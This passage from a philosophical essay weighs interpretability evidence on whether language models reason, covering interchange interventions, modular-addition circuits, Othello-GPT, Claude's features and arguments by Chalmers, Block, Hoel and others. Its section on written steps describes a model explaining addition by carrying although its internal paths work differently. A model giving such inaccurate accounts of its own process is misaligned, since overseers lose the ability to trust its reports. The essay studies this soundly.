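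Their example is a task with four shapes in a row. The answer is "true" if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and compares the two results. Suppose the base input is triangle, triangle, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is "false". In the source input, square, triangle, triangle, triangle, the first pair does not match. If we copy that result into the base run, neither pair counts as matching and the answer becomes "true", although the base shapes are the same. If a network follows this algorithm, copying the values of the corresponding neurons from the source run into the base run should also change its answer to "true".

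Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand in which four neurons hold the first verdict and four others hold the second. Three shapes give 81 possible inputs. The network's output matched the algorithm's on every exchange, including all 531,441 combinations of a base input and a separate source input for each verdict.

A network that learns the task from examples is harder to interpret, because each verdict may be spread over all its neurons. *Distributed alignment search* therefore rotates the activations, which describes the same state with a new set of axes. It looks for a rotation in which exchanging the values on certain axes has the effect the algorithm predicts, and it found one for a trained version of the shapes network. According to *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), a 2023 study by Wu and colleagues made the method practical for large language models.

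The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of exchanges on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and the source are always the same input, this score is the share of answers the network gets right. Geiger and colleagues therefore treat behavior as the simplest causal model, with one variable for the input and one for the output. Behavioral imitation is then agreement at the coarsest level of detail, and researchers can test for more detailed agreement by choosing an algorithm with more intermediate steps.

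Millière and Buckner note that researchers studying large models aim only for approximate agreement. A score of 90 percent leaves one exchange in ten unexplained. Even a perfect score covers only the algorithm's steps and the tested inputs, and several different algorithms may fit the same network.

### How much freedom the mapping may have

The search for an algorithm inside a network can also succeed too easily. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if the mapping between network and algorithm can take any form, not just a rotation, one can map any network that solves a task onto any algorithm that solves it. The network will then appear to follow the algorithm in every test that swaps internal states between runs on actual inputs.

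The proof's most important assumption is that the network never loses information about its input, so different inputs always lead to different states. Each state is then a complete record of the input, like the input memory that let Chalmers's simple device count as a prime-tester. For both the network and the device, the mapping does the calculating.

Sutter and colleagues also tried this on real language models. A sentence introduces Juana and Kristi, then Kristi gives something to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses the order of the names to pick the right one. With a flexible mapping, Pythia models with random, untrained weights matched the algorithm on 100 percent of exchanges, though they could not do the task. With rotations, the match came close to perfect only in a fully trained model.

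A researcher who allows only rotations may therefore miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form, but allowing any mapping lets her find whatever algorithm she is looking for. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance the two risks. Geiger and colleagues think that restricting the theory to rotations would make it too narrow, and they would let experiments settle which mappings are useful.

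Chalmers dealt with his version of the problem by requiring a distinct region for each part of the system. That is probably too strict for language models, where one neuron often helps to represent many things and one thing often involves many neurons. A practical check is to try the same type of mapping on an untrained copy of the model. If it fits the trained model but not the copy, the fit must depend on something the model learned in training. In the Juana and Kristi case, rotations pass this check and the flexible mappings fail it. A study that reports a high score without this comparison deserves much less trust.

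### Two ways of adding on a clock

The most complete explanations come from small networks that do one thing. In modular addition, numbers run around a circle, as on a clock, where 10 + 3 is 1. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues, who trained a network on sums that wrap around at 113, so that 55 + 71 is 13 instead of 126. The network soon got all its training sums right but did badly on sums it had not seen, much as a table of memorized answers would. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on unseen sums jumped to nearly 100 percent.

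The researchers traced the change by switching off parts of the network at different stages of training. They found that a general method had been forming gradually alongside the memorized answers. Training penalized large weights, and the jump came when this penalty had largely removed the memorized answers, which the network no longer needed.

The method treats each number as an angle. The network has the horizontal and vertical position of each number on a circle, and combines them using the formulas that schoolchildren learn in trigonometry:

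cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*

This gives the position of the sum, and the wrapping around happens automatically. The network then scores every possible answer by how close its angle is to that position. With 113 positions on one circle, 13 scores 1 but its neighbors 12 and 14 score 0.998, too small a gap to pick out 13 reliably. So the network uses five circles that turn at different speeds. On a circle where each step is about a quarter turn, 12 and 14 score close to 0, though 17, four steps further on, scores nearly as well as 13. Only 13 scores highest on every circle, so it has the highest total when the network adds the scores.

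Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the Clock and showed that some networks add in another way. They trained networks of two slightly different designs on sums that wrap around at 59. Both designs arranged the numbers in circles, but one used a method they named the Pizza, which takes the point halfway between the two numbers and checks which slice of the circle that point falls in.

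On a clock face, for example, 1 + 1, 8 + 6 and 10 + 4 all come to 2. The midpoint of 1 and 1 is the 1 itself, and the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies between the center and the 7. Both are on the line that joins the 1 and the 7, as is the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 2. Pairs with a different sum have midpoints on a different line. But 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the center of the clock, where all the lines cross and the midpoint does not identify the sum. The network makes up for this by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite.

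The weakness also makes the method identifiable. If we write the two numbers as angles *a* and *b*, the Pizza's score for the right answer on a single circle shrinks by the factor |cos((*a* − *b*)/2)| as the numbers move apart. The score is 1 for 1 + 1, about 0.87 for 8 + 6 and 0 for 10 + 4, whereas the Clock gives all three the same score. When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 percent of the variation in the first network's scores and the Clock formula for only 75 percent. By varying the design, they could make the networks switch sharply from one method to the other, though some networks followed neither.

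Someone could tell the two networks apart by the scores behind their answers but not by the answers alone, just as timing and errors help psychologists choose between theories that predict the same answers. Yet the difference may disappear in a more general description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that remainders can identify a number. For instance, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In both types of network, each group of neurons favors a set of evenly spaced answers, and together the groups single out one. So whether the two networks work in the same way depends on whether one is asking about the circles or the remainders.

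### A game board rebuilt from the moves

Modular addition is a calculation and may have nothing to do with reasoning from premises. Othello-GPT, a small language model, comes closer to such reasoning. In the board game Othello, players place discs on a 64-square board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line, so one move can change much of the board. Li and colleagues trained the model on lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. It learned to continue games with legal moves, even after an opening that they had left out of its training and that accounts for a quarter of all possible games.

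The researchers then trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activations. Linear probes did badly at classifying discs as black or white, though more complicated probes got the error rate down to 1.7 percent. Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes worked almost perfectly if they classified discs as "mine" or "yours" instead, from the viewpoint of the player about to move. Both teams also flipped or erased discs in the model's internal record of the board, and the model then chose moves that were legal on the altered board and not on the real one.

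This fits the working definition of reasoning quite well. The moves so far are like premises, the model works out the board from them as an intermediate state, and the next move depends on the board. Changing one square also changes the moves that square affects, whereas changing a reply in Block's tree has no such effect.

Beckmann and Queloz consider a skeptic who compares the model to a computer model of the climate. A suitable program could pick out the jet streams from the climate model's variables, but we would not conclude that the climate model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz answer that the board is easy to read with a linear probe, that the arrangement of the squares inside the model resembles a real board, and that the model's moves depend on it. Only the last point is a strong reply, because the interventions on the board satisfy all four of Yetman's conditions. The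 resemblance may be partly an effect of the method, since Li and colleagues found a weaker version of it with probes trained on random data, and Beckmann and Queloz have not shown that the model uses it.

The same model also relies on shortcuts. Some neurons apply narrow rules, such as updating certain squares only when a player has moved to A4 and certain neighboring squares are full. Others track how far the game has gone and favor moves that are common late in the game, such as those at the edge. Toward the end, the model seems to depend less on its record of the board, perhaps because simpler rules are good enough when few empty squares remain. A board with 64 squares and fixed rules is also far simpler than the subjects people reason about.

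### Inside commercial models

Researchers at Anthropic have looked for similar structures in the company's Claude models, which nobody can trace completely. One tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that represents a layer's activity with many more units than the layer has, while a penalty keeps most of them at zero. Ideally, each unit stands for one thing, called a *feature*. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to descriptions in several languages and to pictures. When they held it at ten times its normal maximum, the model turned conversations to the bridge and said that it was the bridge.

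This shows that the feature affects what the model writes. But the model never reaches ten times the maximum on its own, so the experiment is weaker evidence of the feature's normal role than an interchange intervention, which uses only states that real inputs produce. Researchers also still disagree about how reliably sparse autoencoders find features the model uses rather than artifacts of the method.

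According to Beckmann and Queloz's summary, Claude 3.5 follows several paths at once to add 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum at about 92, another works out that the last two digits are 95, and a third works out that the last digit is 5. No path determines the answer alone, and the model combines them to get 95. Work on addition in other language models has found similar sets of partial methods.

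Beckmann and Queloz see some resemblance to carrying, since people also add in steps of ten and a hundred. The resemblance is loose, because a child who adds 6 and 9, writes 5 and carries 1 needs the carry before she can finish the tens column, while the model estimates the size of the sum without first working out the last digit. A path that needs only the final digits could be a small table, since there are only 100 pairs of final digits. The model as a whole is still unlike a table of sums, because each path is used for a great many sums.

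Recalling facts can work in the same way. Given the words "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Claude 3.5 uses one path that favors sports in general and another that starts from the name and favors basketball. Other mechanisms are quite unified. Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line by counting the characters so far and comparing the count with the line's length by a kind of rotation, much as the small network adds by turning a circle.

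Researchers have identified a circuit (a group of components that together carry out one operation) that handles the form of a syllogism correctly whatever its subject. Other mechanisms respond to the content and can override the circuit. A model readily accepts that all apples are fruits, given that all apples are edible fruits and all edible fruits are fruits. It less readily accepts that some apples are institutions, given that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, although this also follows. A model that gets an oddly worded problem wrong may therefore have a working inference circuit that other mechanisms override.

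Merullo and colleagues found a way to separate recall from more general processing across a whole model. They identified the weights that, if changed slightly, would worsen the model's predictions on many different texts. These weights presumably belong to machinery the model uses all the time. Other weights matter for only a few texts each, so changing them has almost no effect on average. Removing this second kind suppressed the model's ability to recite passages and answer factual questions from memory, but largely preserved logical reasoning and the ability to answer questions about a text it is given. If the models did everything by recall, removing the weights that support recall should have damaged logical reasoning just as badly.

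### Whether the written steps produce the answer

These studies also bear on the chain of thought. Suppose a model adds 36 and 59 by the paths described above, gives the answer, and then explains that it added 6 and 9, wrote 5 and carried 1. The explanation came after the answer, so it cannot have caused it, and it describes a method that none of those paths follows. The model may have learned from people's writing how people explain addition.

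The steps a model writes before its answer may affect the answer through their content, or they may only give the model extra rounds of processing, as the dots did in the New York University study. An experimenter can tell which is happening by applying the idea of an interchange intervention to the text. She puts a step from one problem's solution into another's and checks whether the final answer changes to the one the new step implies.

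An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the step, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. It may also have reached the same answer along a second path, which is likely in a system that normally uses several at once. The length of the problem matters too. A model that can answer a question in a single pass does not need its written steps, whereas one multiplying two 20-digit numbers would have to do an enormous amount of work in one pass without them. A single figure is therefore unlikely to express how faithful a model's written reasoning is. The maze experiments show that the content of the steps can have no effect on the answer, but Kempt and Lavie's observation that one wrong step tends to spoil the answer suggests that in other cases it does.

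### Understanding or a collection of shortcuts

Beckmann and Queloz think the findings justify speaking of understanding in language models. They start from an idea common among philosophers, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. They then distinguish three levels of understanding. A model has *conceptual* understanding when one internal feature connects many appearances of the same thing, as the bridge feature does. It has *state-of-the-world* understanding when it connects features into facts and, in cases like the Othello board, keeps them up to date. It has *principled* understanding when a compact circuit replaces many separate facts, as in the network that learned to add on a circle. They hold that this evidence makes it increasingly hard to regard the models as real Blockheads.

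Their opponents accept much of the same evidence but describe it differently. Beckmann and Queloz cite Melanie Mitchell, who sees the models as combining heuristics; François Chollet, who speaks of program templates; and Kambhampati, who speaks of procedural knowledge. Beckmann and Queloz reply that a template or a procedure can itself embody a grasp of structure. In their view, the main thing models lack is the ability to work out a new principle on the spot, and they point to ARC, a collection of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. A newer result weakens that point. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *Claude Opus 5*, reports a verified score of 97.5 percent for that model on the first version of the test, though the score does not show how the model found the rules.

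The reply about procedures is sound as far as it goes, but it may also imply that a pocket calculator understands addition, which hardly anyone believes. A calculator, too, applies one compact procedure to every sum that fits on its display. Beckmann and Queloz could say that the network, unlike the calculator, learned its procedure from examples. Block would probably think this important, since he expected an intelligent machine to work things out by general methods of learning. But then the case for understanding rests partly on how the network acquired its circuit, not only on the circuit itself.

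Beckmann and Queloz also concede a good deal to the other side. They describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, ranging from recitation and shallow shortcuts to circuits that capture a principle, all running in parallel with little central control. They compare it to a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and seldom consult one another. People use shortcuts too, but they can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler explanation that covers more cases. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that we should not trust a model's good answers as we trust those of a person who understands, because we cannot tell from the answers which mechanisms produced them.

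The choice between "understanding" and "heuristics" therefore matters less than it seems, and depends a good deal on the task. On either description, the models, unlike a lookup table, contain internal states that many different answers depend on, and when researchers change such a state, the answers change in ways that fit its apparent meaning. The evidence is strongest for the small networks, where researchers have traced nearly the whole computation, and weaker for commercial models, where they have traced a few operations out of a vast number.

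There is no comparable evidence that a model's parts interact as a human reasoner's do. The best-understood cases suggest that they don't, since some models add by multiplying sines and cosines, or by combining a rough estimate with a separately calculated last digit, and nobody learns to add in these ways at school. Researchers also lack such detailed evidence about people. They can put a state from one run of a network into another and check the result against an algorithm, but they cannot do this with a person working out when to leave for the train. Indirect evidence, such as her mistakes and timing, can show how her reasoning is organized only in fairly coarse detail.

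## Which sense the invariance arguments cover

Chalmers's invariance arguments cover organizational emulation, not behavioral imitation. If they succeed, any system with the same causal topology as a reasoner also reasons, but nothing follows about a system that shares only the reasoner's answers. Chalmers drew this limit when he called Turing's test a weak foundation, partly because of Block's lookup tables.

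The arguments also have the form "if this system reasons, so does that one," so they are useful only to someone who already accepts that the first system reasons.

### Answers and organization

Aunt Bertha can serve as the reasoner whom we compare with other systems.

| | Same answers as Aunt Bertha | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same organization | Her brain with a chip in place of each neuron | A copy that rounds off tiny differences in her brain activity, and so sometimes says something else that she might have said |
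| Different organization | Block's machine, filled with exactly the replies she would give; a Martian who happens to reply exactly as she would | ELIZA |

The invariance arguments apply to both systems with her organization, even though one of them sometimes answers differently from her. They do not apply to the machine, the Martian or ELIZA. Block thinks the machine has no intelligence and the Martian plainly does, although both give her answers and neither has her organization. To tell these two apart, we would have to know which differences in organization matter.

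### What the arguments imply about language models

In the replacement argument, surgeons swap a man's neurons for chips one at a time, but no such series of swaps leads from a brain to a model trained on text. Training usually starts from random weights, and no part of the network takes over the job of a particular neuron. Even if a model trained on everything Aunt Bertha had written answered her letters just as she would, it would have learned from her writing rather than her brain.

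The argument requires every change to preserve the pattern of interaction. One could imagine a long series of small changes that turned a brain into a language model, but some of them would not preserve that pattern. Such a series can prove little even if every step preserves the answers. McDermott's conversion of a working model of Aunt Bertha into a table preserves her answers at every step but loses her organization by the end.

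The arguments apply to copies of a language model. The same weights can run on different kinds of chip or, in principle, on slips of paper. If the activations interact in the same pattern in every copy, then on Chalmers's view either all the copies reason or none do.

None of this shows that language models fail to reason. Chalmers claims that anything that implements a computation in a certain class has a mind, but he doesn't say how many computations belong to the class or how much they differ. Even if every exact copy of a clock tells the time, a sundial may tell it too. A critic who argues that a model cannot reason because it isn't organized like a person assumes that only human organization makes reasoning possible, which Block called chauvinism.

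Chalmers's argument from causal roles might apply to a language model even though the replacement argument does not, because a system could have states with the causal roles of beliefs without having anything that corresponds to a neuron. How closely those roles must resemble a person's depends on how finely we compare them.

### How fine the description must be

According to Chalmers, every system has a causal topology at several levels, and the one that matters for the mind is "fine enough to determine the causation of behavior". For the brain, he thinks this is probably the level of neurons or a coarser one.

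A lookup table seems to meet this condition, because a list of its entries and its current position determines everything it will print. Describing Aunt Bertha instead of the table doesn't avoid the problem, because the tree of conversations also describes her, by listing what she would say to every possible remark for an hour. If "determine" only means "predict", the tree determines her typed replies perfectly, and Block's machine fits the description exactly. To exclude the machine, one has to insist on causation. Her replies come from beliefs that affect one another, and the tree leaves these out. That is why Chalmers also needs to require that the description have parts, each matching a separate part of the system.

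This raises the further problem of how large a part may be. Chalmers says that we can replace "sufficiently small parts" of a system with others that perform the same local function. What goes on inside the replacement doesn't matter, so in principle the chip that replaces a neuron could be a small lookup table. If a part could be as large as the whole brain, Block's machine would be an acceptable replacement too, at least for an hour of typing. A surgeon could replace a single neuron with a table, then a patch of cortex, then half the brain, and the replacement argument doesn't specify where she should stop.

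The size of the tables would stop her in practice. A part with 20 inputs, each either on or off, needs a table of about a million entries to cover every combination. With 300 inputs, the table would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Many neurons receive thousands of inputs, so a chip that replaced one would have to combine its inputs instead of listing every case. This limit rules out large tables in any brain that could exist, but it does not show which parts matter to reasoning.

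Too fine a grain causes the opposite problem. Chalmers allows that brains may differ significantly in organization between people. If we compare them neuron by neuron, Aunt Bertha shares her organization with an exact copy of herself but not with her nephew. This is harmless if we claim only that copying her organization is enough for reasoning, since her nephew may reason with a different one. But if we make her neuron-level organization a requirement, we must deny that her nephew, the Martians, or anyone else organized differently reasons.

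So a defender of copies can describe their organization in as much detail as she likes. But to judge a language model by its organization, we need a description coarse enough to include the Martians and fine enough to exclude Block's machine.

### States that work as premises and conclusions

Chalmers thinks the mind probably has complex structure at levels coarser than neurons, and that this structure is central to explaining human thought. The working definition of reasoning gives one such level, where a reasoner needs some states that serve as premises and others that serve as intermediate conclusions. It must also be able to revise them, so that when a premise changes, the conclusions that depended on it change too. If the traveler learns that the walk to the station takes an hour, she changes her mind about when to leave but not about who is giving the speeches.

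Block's Martians pass this test even if they translate each sentence into an internal language before drawing conclusions from it. His machine fails, because changing one of Aunt Bertha's replies has no effect on what she says later. Othello-GPT passes in one small domain, since changing a square in its internal representation of the board changes the moves it predicts.

A spreadsheet also passes. Suppose one cell contains the time of the last train and another the length of the walk. A third subtracts the walk from the train time to give the time to leave, and a fourth compares that with the end of the speeches. Changing the length of the walk changes the results that depend on it, but few people would say that the spreadsheet is reasoning about trains.

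The spreadsheet can be excluded because it can connect very little. If a friend offers to drive the traveler to the station, she can work out that she may be able to hear the speeches to the end, even if she has never had to think about cars and speeches together. The spreadsheet can't do this because it has no cell for the offer. This is a better reason to exclude it than the fact that a person wrote its formulas. Block thought his machine would be just as unintelligent if nobody had written its replies, which suggests that a system's origin doesn't matter.

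We could therefore add that a reasoner must be able to connect premises that nobody has connected for it. This ability comes in degrees, and a small network that has learned only modular addition has almost none. Large language models seem to have a great deal, judging by the range of questions they can answer, but researchers have found the internal states that the definition requires in only a few kinds of task. On this definition, a model might reason about one question and rely on a shortcut for the next.

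A definition of this kind also makes the invariance argument less important. If reasoning is just having states with these roles, then a system that has them reasons by definition, and no imaginary surgery is needed to prove it. The disagreement is then about whether these are the right roles and whether a given system has states that play them.

### One circuit, two organizations

Even after we choose a grain, there may be no single answer to how a system is organized. Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* describes an electronic gate with two inputs. It outputs 5 to 10 volts if both inputs are above 5 volts, less than 2.5 volts if both are below 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 volts otherwise.

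If we count anything above 5 volts as 1 and anything lower as 0, the device outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it is an AND gate. If we put the dividing line at 2.5 volts instead, the same device outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, so it is an OR gate. For example, with inputs of 1 volt and 7 volts, it might put out 4 volts. The inputs count as 0 and 1 with either dividing line, but the output is 0 if the line is at 5 volts and 1 if it is at 2.5.

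Shagrir also describes a gate that works as an AND gate on both counts. A row of four gates that alternates the two kinds performs AND four times on one count and AND, OR, AND, OR on the other. He argues that engineers could build circuits of any size from such gates, each implementing two different automata of equal complexity at once. The circuits would meet Chalmers's conditions, because each gate is a separate region and responds reliably to every input. Unlike Putnam's treatment of the rock, the construction does not group unrelated physical states together.

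If implementing the right automaton is enough for a mind, one such circuit could have two minds, and Shagrir takes this as a reason to doubt that it is enough. Chalmers had already accepted that one lump of matter might have more than one mind, as a computer running two sophisticated programs might. Shagrir finds this more troubling than Chalmers does, because the extra mind would be deluded and would have no effect on anything.

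The same problem arises for reasoning. Suppose the gate's inputs stand for "it is a weekday" and "it is before ten", and its output stands for "there is a train". Given inputs of 1 volt and 7 volts, the gate's conclusion is that there is no train on one interpretation of the voltages, and that there is a train on the other. An obvious reply is that its real conclusion is the one that determines what it does. If the output rings a bell only when it is above 5 volts, the gate is working as an AND gate.

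Shagrir answers a similar proposal by imagining an output that moves an arm slightly at middle voltages. We can count that slight movement as either moving or staying still, so the ambiguity returns. Specifying the physical movements exactly would remove it, but we would then be distinguishing minds largely by their inputs and outputs, which comes close to behaviorism. A robot with metal arms could also never be mentally equivalent to a person.

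This matters little for faithful copies, because a copy that preserved all three voltage ranges would implement every automaton the original did, and so would reason if the original did. It matters more for studies of language models. Researchers who map a network's activations onto the steps of an algorithm may find that a different algorithm of equal complexity fits just as well, and both findings may be correct. But Shagrir designed his gates to implement more than one automaton, and he accepts that ordinary systems may often implement only one of a given complexity. His example gives no reason to expect a trained network to contain a second, unrelated line of reasoning by chance.

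### From a lookup table to the absence of a mind

Whereas Chalmers argues from a mind to its copies, other philosophers and scientists have used the possibility of imitation to cast doubt on AI minds. Their arguments concern consciousness, but a critic of language models might try to adapt them to reasoning.

Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, starts from how scientists could test a theory of consciousness. They would compare what the theory predicts a system experiences, based on how the system works, with what they infer from its behavior, such as its reports. Replacing the system with one that behaves identically but works differently leaves those inferences unchanged. If the theory's predictions change, they no longer match the inferences, and Hoel counts the theory as refuted. If its predictions depend only on behavior, they can never conflict with the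 inferences, and he counts the theory as trivial.

Hoel then connects a language model to a lookup table. According to a mathematical theorem, a network with a single layer between input and output can approximate the model's outputs as closely as one likes, if the layer is wide enough. A lookup table can reproduce that network's outputs. A theory that counts the language model as conscious must either count the table as conscious too, which makes the theory trivial, or treat the two differently, in which case replacing the model with the table refutes the theory. Hoel concludes that if any acceptable theory of consciousness exists, language models are not conscious.

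Hoel exempts people mainly because they learn continually. Every experience may change the brain, so a fixed table cannot replace it. A released model's weights normally stay the same, and its software gives it the whole conversation again at each turn. Hoel also points out that nobody knows whether a table equivalent to a brain could be constructed, whereas known methods could in principle convert a language model into an equivalent table. For any model in common use, that table would be far too large to build.

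The argument proves too much when adapted to reasoning. Hoel himself mentions that different algorithms can sort a list. Bubble sort repeatedly swaps neighboring items that are in the wrong order, while merge sort splits the list, sorts the pieces and combines them, but both give the same sorted list. The adapted argument would imply that the claim that a computer uses bubble sort is either refuted, because someone could swap in merge sort, or trivial. The claim is neither, because we can test it by watching the steps or changing an item halfway through.

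Hoel's argument depends on behavior being the only evidence, which he thinks is the case for consciousness in language models, but evidence about reasoning can also come from inside a system. His chain of substitutions also replaces many layers with a single one, and he lists depth among the properties that disappear. Without depth, no layer can hold a conclusion for later layers to use. The chain therefore shows that something without intermediate conclusions could give the model's answers, as Block had argued about people, but it doesn't show that the model has none.

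Continual learning doesn't separate people from models in reasoning either. A child doing long multiplication on paper rereads her earlier lines at each step, much as a language model reprocesses the earlier part of a conversation, but she is still working out the answer. Someone with severe amnesia may form almost no lasting memories but still be able to work out when to leave for a train.

### Mimicry as a reason for doubt

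In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) argue for doubting robot consciousness, not for denying it. They call a being behaviorally sophisticated if it can pursue goals, communicate and cooperate in complex ways, and they assume that such beings have evolved, or will evolve, at least a thousand times in the observable universe. If humans were among the few that were conscious, we would be inexplicably lucky, much as if we were at the exact center of the universe. They conclude that, without special reasons for doubt, we should assume that behaviorally sophisticated aliens are conscious.

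*Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* uses this principle to argue that consciousness can exist in very different materials. Chalmers reached a similar conclusion by imagining parts being replaced one by one. The argument from aliens doesn't rely on replacement, and it covers beings whose organization may be quite unlike ours, such as Block's Martians.

Schwitzgebel and Pober think that the assumption fails for a robot designed to mimic the outward signs of consciousness. Such a robot may give a friendly greeting because its makers wanted it to seem friendly, so the greeting is poor evidence of friendly feeling. *New in Draft* (2024), a blog post announcing a draft of the paper, includes ChatGPT and Claude among the systems the argument covers. In slides for a talk, Pober and Schwitzgebel (2024) add that it does not cover AI built on other principles. They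 think a system's history affects what we may conclude from its behavior, but they don't claim that history determines whether the system is conscious.

Part of the mimicry argument carries over to reasoning. A language model learned to write "therefore" and "let me check that" from text written by people, so these phrases are weak evidence that it is inferring or checking anything. But a correct answer to a new problem is harder to mimic than a friendly greeting, and a system can't produce a valid new proof just by copying how proofs look. Developers also train many models on problems with checkable solutions, which rewards correct answers rather than resemblance to a person, so the argument applies less clearly to abilities that come from this training.

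However, such training usually rewards the final answer, and the steps a model writes before it may still take much of their form from imitation. The maze experiments showed that these steps need not describe how the model found its answer. Mimicry is therefore a good reason to distrust a model's account of how it reached an answer, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it worked the answer out.
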